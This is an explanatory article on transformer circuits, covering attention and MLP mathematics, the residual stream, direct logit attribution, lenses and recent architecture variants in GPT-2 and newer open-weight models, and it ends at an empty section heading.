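# Transformer circuits: how attention and MLP layers combine to produce a model's behaviour

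## How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, by combining information from different positions in it. Today's large language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer circuit is a subset of the network's parts, and the connections between them, that accounts for a specific behaviour on a specified set of inputs, such as completing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Studying circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

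Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, working largely at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a replacement for recurrent networks in machine translation. Recurrent networks process a sentence one token after another, so they make poor use of parallel hardware. The original transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Most language models since then keep only the decoder. A decoder-only transformer takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The fragment "Paris is the capital of" will serve as the example.

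### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the classic circuit work, has a list of 50,257 tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built the list by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging frequent neighbours into longer units. Common words therefore become single tokens, rare words become several, and the model can represent any string. The example becomes five tokens, one for each word.

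The embedding then turns each token into a vector. It is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the list (768 numbers per row in the smallest GPT-2), and the model looks up the token's row. At this stage the vector for "Paris" is the same in every text, whether it means the city or the prince of Troy. It also doesn't show where the word is in the sentence, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the position. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves of different frequencies for this. They also tried vectors learned in training and got nearly identical results. GPT-2 uses learned vectors, one for each of the 1,024 positions it can handle.

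The five vectors now pass through a stack of blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Only the attention layer moves information between positions, because the MLP layer works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting the vector's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each layer. In GPT-2, Radford and colleagues moved this step to the input of each layer and added another after the final layer. Circuit papers often omit normalisation from their equations. Elhage and colleagues justify this on the grounds that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling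 factor, though that factor varies with the input. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) also omit it when building intuition in *Formulation*, a set of course notes on the mathematics of transformers.

### One attention step with numbers

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices of its own. Three of them turn the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query, a key and a value:

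$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are short vectors, of 64 numbers each in the smallest GPT-2. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

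The division is meant to help training. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores push the softmax into a region where its output hardly responds to small changes, which makes the gradients used for training very small.

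A causal mask then sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ is later than $i$. The softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to average the values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Together, the weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to a vector of length 768, and the head adds the result, $h_i$, to the residual stream.

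Suppose a head is at the third token of the example, "the", and its query has dot products of 16 with the key of "Paris", 8 with that of "is" and 0 with its own. (The numbers are invented.) Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and most of what the head passes on at "the" comes from "Paris". If the three values, shortened to two numbers each, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average is about (0.76, 0.33).

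Without the mask, the fourth token, "capital", would have entered the sum with a score of 3 and taken about 0.64 of the weight. The mask sets its score to minus infinity, so its exponential, and therefore its weight, is zero. In training, this stops the model from reading the word it has to predict.

Several attention heads work better than one because a single head has only one attention pattern per position, and averaging blurs together the information it draws from different positions. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. Within each head, the query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

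### The MLP layer

After attention comes a small two-layer network, which the model applies to each position separately with the same weights:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, often to four times its length, and $W_{\text{out}}$ returns it to its original length. The function $g$ acts on each intermediate number separately. In the original transformer it is $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 uses a smoothed version called GELU, according to *Run GPT-2 with Keras 3*, zeromodels' page for a converted copy of the model. Without $g$, the layer could do no more than a single linear map, because the two matrices could be multiplied into one.

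Each intermediate number is a neuron. Loftus and colleagues treat a neuron as a pattern detector whose input weights form a template. The dot product measures how well the current vector fits the template, and the result scales the neuron's fixed output vector. With the original $g$, a neuron with an input of 1.5 adds 1.5 times its output vector to the sum, and a neuron with an input of −2 adds nothing.

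### From the last vector to a probability

The model predicts the word after "of" from the final vector at "of", to which each attention layer can add information from "Paris" and "capital". After a last normalisation, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one number, a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. A softmax, the same function as in attention, turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the numbers that represent "France" as an input are also used to compute its logit as an output.

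Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect the prediction. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits. If the logit for "France" is 3 higher than the logit for "Germany", "France" is about 20 times as likely. Circuit researchers therefore usually measure a behaviour by the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one.

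To write text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The model uses context only in its blocks. A model with only an embedding and an unembedding could still produce predictions, but only from the current token, so it would make the same predictions after "of" in every sentence.

### What training settles

All the matrices start as random numbers, and training changes them. The model receives text and predicts each next token. Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, in effect describes the targets as the input shifted by one token. Because of the mask, a stretch of 1,024 tokens yields a prediction at every position in a single pass. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over positions. An algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every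 weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected slightly over eight million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, from links that Reddit users had approved.

People choose the number and size of the attention heads, but the many small adjustments made during training determine what each head does. The program doesn't assign any head to grammar or names, and the loss doesn't reward a tidy division of labour. The only way to learn a head's function is to examine the finished network. Vaswani and colleagues already did a little of this when they looked at the attention patterns of their translation models. They saw that individual heads had learned different tasks, many of them apparently related to sentence structure.

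An attention pattern shows which positions a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them or whether any later layer uses that information. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, Singh (2026) warns that attention weights alone have repeatedly failed to identify the algorithm a model implements.

### GPT-2 small

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The smallest has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Documentation from the software company MosaicML lists 12 heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer for a GPT-2 of this size, which makes a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

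| Part | Matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, also used as unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38.6 million |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 0.8 million |
| Attention, 12 layers | four of 768 × 768 per layer | 28.3 million |
| MLP, 12 layers | two of 768 × 3,072 per layer | 56.6 million |

Together with about 0.1 million smaller terms, these add up to 124 million. The original paper gives 117 million, and older work often uses that number as the model's name. According to OpenAI's notes to the code, in a copy hosted on DagsHub, the lower figure was a counting error. The MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights in the blocks, although the early circuit work dealt mostly with attention.

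GPT-2 small is weak by current standards, but researchers use it because anyone can download it, run it on modest hardware and intervene on every head in turn. It also handles ordinary English well enough to show behaviours worth explaining. In mid-2026 its Hugging Face page still showed about ten million downloads a month.

### How current open-weight models differ

Tracing a circuit requires access to a model's weights, so most researchers can only study current models whose weights are published. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, compares the eleven strongest of these open-weight models on one leaderboard as of September 2026. They range from 27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and no single design prevails. (The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model yet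 according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).) All eleven still follow the outline above, in which tokens are embedded, pass through alternating layers that mix positions and layers that do not, and are then unembedded. The models differ inside the layers, and several of these differences affect what a circuit can look like.

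Many models no longer add a position vector at the bottom. With rotary position encoding, a head instead rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens:

$$s_{ij} \propto q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

In GPT-2, one can look for a head that always attends to the previous token by checking how it treats the position vectors. Rotary models have no such vectors and instead apply position information separately inside each head. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with no position encoding. The model still gets information about token order from the causal mask and from layers that process tokens in sequence.

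Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values while each keeps its own queries. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter model for code and general use, which has only four such sets per layer. The heads in a group can still have different attention patterns, but they are no longer fully separate, so a researcher who changes a key or value changes it for the whole group. This seems to be a minor complication. Singh rates grouped-query and ordinary attention as equally analysable, at 6 out of 10, though these ratings are one person's judgement and are weak evidence on their own.

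Gated MLP layers, another common change, give each neuron two sets of input weights and multiply the results:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\big(g(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{in}}\,x\big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A neuron now responds to a conjunction of two templates, and since the second factor can be negative it can push its output vector in either direction. Reading a neuron as a single pattern detector no longer quite works.

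Other changes restrict which tokens a head can attend to. Under sliding-window attention, a head can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Mellum 2 uses sliding windows in three of every four layers, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the eleven models in the survey, uses them in 60 of its 70. This can narrow the search for a circuit, because a head that copies something from far back in a single step must be in one of the few unrestricted layers. But information can also move forward window by window through several layers, which is harder to trace.

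In sparse attention, each query attends to only some of the earlier tokens, which the model chooses separately for each query. The attention pattern therefore depends on both the selection and the attention scores. In GLM-5.3 and a few other models, later layers reuse a selection made by an earlier layer. This passes information between layers outside the residual stream, so tracing only what layers read from and write to the stream would miss it.

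Linear attention departs furthest from the original. All the mechanisms so far keep a separate key and value for each token they can use. A linear-attention layer keeps only a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which it updates with each token. In the simplest version

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad r_t = S_t\, q_t$$

Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets. But linear layers keep no list of past tokens to consult, and newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet also fade and overwrite parts of the matrix, so there is no ordinary attention pattern to read. Designers therefore combine linear layers with softmax layers, the original kind. Solar Open 2 has three linear layers for every softmax layer, and its makers estimate that a context of a million tokens takes about a quarter of the memory and computation that an all-softmax design would need. In Tan and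 colleagues' hand-picked inventory, none of the 6 models from 2022–2023 combined different mechanisms, while 17 of the 27 from 2026 did, including models that combine windowed with full attention. All eleven of the leading models keep some layers that can retrieve individual tokens.

At least one study has directly tested how mixing linear and softmax attention layers affects a circuit. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave mixed models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They cut off Qwen3.5-9B, which has 24 linear and 8 softmax layers, at successive depths and found no retrieval until they included one particular softmax layer. They then took the output, at the last token, of the three linear layers just before it in a prompt about one key and copied it into a prompt about another. In 99 of 100 pairs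 of prompts, the model then gave the value of the first key. The copied output affected the answer mainly through the softmax layer's query and hardly changed its keys. The linear layers therefore specify which key to look up and the softmax layer retrieves its value, so an analysis of the softmax heads alone would miss how the model selects the key.

In this experiment, copying the output of any one of the three linear layers had no effect; only copying all three together did, so a search that tests one layer at a time would have missed them. Copying the matrix $S$ from all three layers, just before the last token, redirected the answer as reliably as copying their output, so a circuit can also hold information in this running state. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, no single group was enough, and Zeng and colleagues had to copy several at once. The task is artificial, and how far the division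 of labour extends to ordinary text is an open question.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring few. Mellum 2 has 64 experts and uses 8 at a time, so 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters are active for any one token. Kimi K2, a 2025 Moonshot model, uses 8 of 384, according to the table in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The neurons that can take part in a circuit therefore vary from token to token. Two prompts that differ in a single word may use different experts at that word, which makes the prompts harder to compare, and a full account would also have to explain the router's choice.

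Evidence on how much this matters in practice is thin. Zeng and colleagues tested only one mixture-of-experts Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, alongside the 27-billion model, in which every parameter is active. Removing the linear layers that direct the lookup left the 27-billion model's accuracy at 1.00, because it had other ways to reach the answer, but reduced the mixture-of-experts model's accuracy to 0.34. The models also differ in depth and many other respects, and Zeng and colleagues leave a systematic comparison to later work.

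## The residual stream

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream, the running sum at each token position, as a communication channel because the layers exchange information only through it and it does no processing itself. In the usual shorthand, layers read from and write to the stream.

Let $x^{0}$ be the embedding plus the position vector at one position, and number the blocks from 1 to $L$. Block $\ell$ updates the stream by

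$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} a^{\ell,h} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP layer, which reads the stream after the heads have written to it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the rule in this form, leaving out biases and normalisation. Vaswani and colleagues had described the heads differently, placing their averages end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one piece per head gives the same result as adding up separate heads.

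Applying the rule block after block gives the final vector:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} a^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell}$$

In GPT-2 small, the final residual stream is a sum of 157 vectors: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. These vectors are not independent, because each head and MLP computes its output from what earlier parts have written.

The input to every layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so whatever a head wrote in block 1 is still one of the terms that block 12 reads. In a plain stack, layer 12 would receive only the output of layer 11. The whole model is therefore a directed graph, with an edge from each part to every part that can read its output, and a circuit is a small part of this graph. In Chen and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small, a head receives edges from the embedding and from everything in earlier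 blocks, an MLP layer also receives them from the heads in its own block, and the output receives them from every part. That makes 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Since heads also read the streams at earlier positions, a path can start at one token and end at another.

### Virtual weights and shared space

An edge has a strength that one can calculate from the weights. An earlier MLP layer writes $W_{\text{out}}$ times its neuron activations, and a later one multiplies the stream by its own $W_{\text{in}}$. The product

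$$W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\; W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}$$

therefore connects the two layers directly, however many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. For a pair of neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector with the second neuron's input weights. If it is 0.5 and the first neuron has an activation of 2, the first adds 1 to the second's input, normalisation aside. Multiplying the embedding by the unembedding gives the virtual weights of the path that skips every layer, which often captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

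The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything. Suppose one rotated every vector in the stream by a matrix $R$, replacing each $W_{\text{out}}$ with $R\,W_{\text{out}}$ and each $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$. Since $R^{\top}R$ is the identity, the virtual weights and the model's predictions would stay the same. The stream therefore has no privileged basis. Neurons do have one, because the function $g$ acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change its result, so it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron responds to.

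The residual stream represents information as directions, and groups of directions form subspaces that can work as separate channels. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each head writes to a subspace of at most 64. Two heads can write to different subspaces without interfering, and a later head can read from one and not the other. What a head or MLP layer writes stays in the stream unless a later one writes its negative.

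However, the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have written to the stream and another 18,432 have yet to read from it. Each group is 24 times the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues put this ratio at about 100 for a 50-layer model. The directions that different neurons use must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by deleting what earlier components wrote. But a shortage of space may not be the whole explanation, because Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and found that it used only about a quarter of the stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth.

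### Direct logit attribution

Let $d$ be the unembedding matrix's row for the right answer minus its row for a chosen wrong one. The logit difference is then $d \cdot x^{L}$, and because $x^{L}$ is a sum,

$$d \cdot x^{L} = d \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} d \cdot a^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} d \cdot m^{\ell}$$

Each term is the amount that one part adds directly to the logit difference. Calculating these terms is called direct logit attribution. Take "Paris is the capital of", with "France" as the right answer and "Germany" as the wrong one, and suppose that only four terms differ from zero (the numbers are invented):

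| Part | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector at "of" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Head A | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Head B | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| An MLP layer | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The logit difference is 2.5, and $e^{2.5}$ is about 12.2, so the model assigns "France" about 12 times the probability of "Germany". Head A contributes most to this difference, while head B shifts it towards the wrong answer, "Germany".

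Each term can be split further. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's contribution by source token. This could show, for example, that most of head A's 1.9 came from "Paris". An MLP layer's output can be split by neuron in the same way.

At that finer scale, much of what the parts contribute cancels out. In the eighteen models that Oskin examined, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. A single prediction therefore appeared to need between 3,000 and 200,000 neurons and attention channels (single dimensions of a head's value vector) when measured against the sum of all contributions regardless of sign, but only dozens when measured against the net total.

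### Effects that pass through later parts

Suppose head A attends to "Paris" only because a head in an earlier block added something to its query. Without the earlier head, the 1.9 would disappear, yet direct attribution may give the earlier head a contribution of zero because the method measures only an output's direct effect on the logits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that measuring indirect effects through later layers requires interventions, in which researchers change an activation and let the rest of the model recompute.

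*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares the direct and total effects of parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on multiple-choice questions. For the 45 parts with the highest direct effects, it measures the total effect by activation patching, which copies a part's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The two measures sometimes disagreed. One part had most of its effect through later heads that raised the logit of the correct letter. In principle, an indirect effect can completely cancel a direct one.

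Deletion causes the opposite error, where a component gets credit for something that never reaches the output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in one layer wrote roughly the negative of what a head in the first layer had written, removing about 90% of it. When the researchers stopped these six heads from copying the first-layer head's output, most of that output survived, so the deletion was a response to it.

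Janiak and colleagues then chose prompts on which attribution gave the first-layer head a large positive contribution. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". If the head had been using the sentence to choose "bottom" over "top", giving it unrelated text as input should have removed its contribution. The contribution hardly changed across 300 random texts, while the same test severely changed the contributions of other high-scoring heads. They studied one head in one small model, so the result shows that this error can happen but not how common it is. They recommend adding activation patching and using prompts with different right answers, so that a constant contribution like this one averages out.

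### The normalisation objection

The equations above leave out the last normalisation. Its only step that cannot be merged into the neighbouring weights is dividing the final vector by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so each part's effect on the logits depends on the other parts, and the logits are not strictly a sum of separate contributions.

Researchers usually handle this by running the model, recording the number it divided by, and treating that number as a constant. The sum is then exact for that run. In the example, the four contributions might have been 1.6, 7.6, −2.4 and 3.2 before normalisation, with a standard deviation of 4.

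Freezing the scale makes the contributions add up correctly, but it doesn't predict what the model would output without a part. With the scale fixed at 4, removing head A would leave a logit difference of 0.6. If the remaining vector had a standard deviation of 3, the actual difference would be 0.8. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tests how much this matters for a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years. The test changed one part's output only along its direct path to the logits and let the normalisation adjust. The results differed from simple attribution only in size, so freezing the scale did not affect the conclusions, at least in that case.

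### The logit lens

Attribution applies the unembedding to one part's output. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to the whole stream partway through the model:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x^{\ell})\big)$$

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if no later layer added anything. In the table above, the lens corresponds to the column of running totals and attribution to the column of contributions. (The match is only approximate, because the lens normalises each intermediate vector by its own scale.) The lens can therefore show where in the model an answer appears, and attribution can show which part contributed to it. Elhage and colleagues preferred to study the contributions because the stream is only their sum.

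Early layers may represent a word in a different direction from the one the unembedding uses. Two refinements of the logit lens correct for this. The tuned lens learns a map from each layer to the last, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect that a small change at a layer has on the final vector. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the directions that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens assign to the same word in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model. The two directions were almost perpendicular at layer 8 (cosine 0.06) and became similar only near the final layer.

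No lens shows whether the model uses the information that the lens reads out. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last token. Replacing the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, for instance from Austin to Sacramento, but the model did not use the copy at the last token. A lens can also miss information that the model uses. On prompts asking for a word's opposite, the Jacobian lens often could not read the word at its own token, even though copying in the whole vector for another word changed the answer 80% of the time.

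### Several streams, or a choice of earlier outputs

Some recent models have changed the residual connection itself. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with $n$ parallel ones, usually four. If $X_k$ holds the streams as rows, the rule for layer $k$ (counting attention and MLP layers separately) is

$$X_{k+1} = M_k X_k + w_k\,F_k(r_k X_k)$$

The weights $r_k$ combine the streams into one input, $w_k$ distributes the layer's output among them, and the matrix $M_k$ mixes the streams with each other. In a 27-billion-parameter model, *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) found that repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 and made training unstable. Its version, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, requires every entry of $M_k$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, so that mixing only averages the streams. With four streams, this version adds 6.7% to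 training time. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models use it.

In an ordinary residual stream, the running sum grows with depth, so each new layer makes up a smaller share of it. To address this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot AI, in *Attention Residuals* (2026), give each layer softmax weights that set how much it takes from each earlier output. Raschka's explainer, also titled *Attention Residuals*, notes that a layer's query is the same for all tokens but the keys come from the earlier outputs, so the weights can still vary by token. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so a block version adds up outputs within each block of layers as usual and applies the weights only to the block totals. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, uses attention residuals, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*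 (2026) describes a model that uses the block version.

Much of the additive picture survives in both designs. Write $o_i$ for the output of layer $i$, with $o_0$ as the embedding. The input to layer $k$ is still a weighted sum:

$$z_k = \sum_{i<k} c_{i\to k}\; o_i$$

In an ordinary transformer, every coefficient $c_{i\to k}$ is 1. With full attention residuals, the coefficient is the softmax weight. With hyper-connections, multiplying out the update rule gives the coefficient of a layer's output as $c_{i\to k} = r_k M_{k-1}\cdots M_{i+1} w_i$, which is also a single number. Any part can still feed any later part. One can still calculate virtual weights and direct contributions by recording the coefficients from a run and holding them fixed, much as one freezes the normalisation scale.

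How much the coefficients vary from token to token therefore matters. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. A typical attention or MLP layer used about two of the four streams, and most tokens in a text shared the same dominant stream. Replacing the mixing matrices in the first 22 layers with the identity, which stops the streams from mixing there, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 41%. Replacing each of those matrices with its own average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%. In the remaining layers, even using the identity raised it by only 1.9%. Fixed matrices therefore describe the mixing in this model well, although they tested overall performance and did not trace a circuit.

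The streams aren't interchangeable copies, however. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) set two similar streams in a 781-million-parameter model to zero, then restored each one separately. Restoring one undid 82% of the damage on average, and restoring the other undid 67%.

The logit lens is harder to apply to models with hyper-connections or attention residuals. With hyper-connections, one must decide how to combine the streams before unembedding them. With attention residuals, each layer has its own weighted sum, so there is no single running total to read. Attention residuals also add a new kind of indirect effect, which attribution with frozen softmax weights would miss. Because these weights sum to one, when an early part gets more weight, a later layer takes less from all the others.

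## What a single attention head does

The heads in a layer read the same residual stream in parallel, and none of them can read what another head in that layer writes. Their outputs add up in the stream. One can therefore work out what a head does from the vectors it reads, without considering the rest of its layer.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Substituting the formulas for the query, key and value into the attention step removes all three vectors from it:

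$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head looks. The matrix $W_O W_V$ is its OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations. If two later tokens both give "Paris" a weight of 0.67, the head adds the same vector on account of "Paris" at both positions, whatever the two tokens are. (With rotary position encoding, a rotation that depends on distance sits between $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance.)

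In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so its rank is at most 64. Two vectors that differ only within the OV circuit's null space, which has at least 704 dimensions, therefore produce the same output from that circuit. Each product has 589,824 entries, determined by only 98,304 weights. The individual numbers in a value vector have no fixed meaning, because multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse changes the value vectors but leaves the OV circuit, and so the head's output, the same.

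### One layer as a table of rules

Elhage and colleagues applied this split to a model with one layer of 12 heads and no MLP layers. Let $t_j$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 at the entry for token $j$, and let $W_E$ be the embedding with one column per token. Leaving out normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\; t_j$$

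Each term is a path from a token to the logits. The first is the direct path, which skips the attention layer, and each of the others passes through one head. The logits are a linear function of the tokens when the attention patterns are held fixed.

The attention scores also depend directly on the tokens, through the matrix $W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K W_E$ (position adds further terms). Each head therefore amounts to two tables with a row and a column for every token. The first gives how strongly a token B attends to an earlier token A, and the second gives how much attending to A raises the logit of a next token C. Together they produce rules of the form "A … B, then C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one rule raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". Many of these rules copy earlier text.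 The name "Ralph" is often one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

Reading the rules off the weights is still hard. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. A score alone doesn't determine the attention weight, because the softmax also depends on the other tokens in the text. An entry near zero may only mean that another head already performs that function. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding this model to understanding a very large linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but is too large for anyone to hold in mind.

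The split into two tables also explains a kind of error. Suppose a head learns that "keep … in" often leads to "mind" and "keep … at" to "bay". The QK circuit can set how much "in" and "at" each attend to "keep", and the OV circuit can set how much "keep" raises "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head depends on all three words at once. Say the attention weights are 0.6 from "in" and 0.3 from "at", and full attention to "keep" would add 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay". (The numbers are invented.)

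| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| keep … at | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and the ratio between the two columns is 3 to 2 in both rows. The direct path from "at" could lower the score for "mind", but it would do so after every "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head could separate the two phrases. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors among the largest entries of their tables. They did not measure how much the errors harmed the model's performance, and they expected other effects to partly mask them in larger models.

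### A test for copying

To find copying without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$, the matrix that maps the attended token to its effect on the logits. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is positive, the combination raises its own logits. For example, it might give plural words positive entries and singular words negative ones, so that attending to a plural word raises the logits of other plurals and lowers those of singulars. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

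The test can mislead, because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Take a made-up vocabulary of two tokens and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2\\ -3 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries (here −1 + 4), which give each token's effect on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues treated the eigenvalue test as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

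The eigenvalue test also assumes that a head copies tokens. In slightly larger models, researchers saw heads that carried over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) therefore describes copying in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a model represents, usually as directions. A copying head turns a feature for X into a feature that makes the model output X. In a small model, the embedding and unembedding roughly approximate these two sets of features, which is why the test worked there.

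### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

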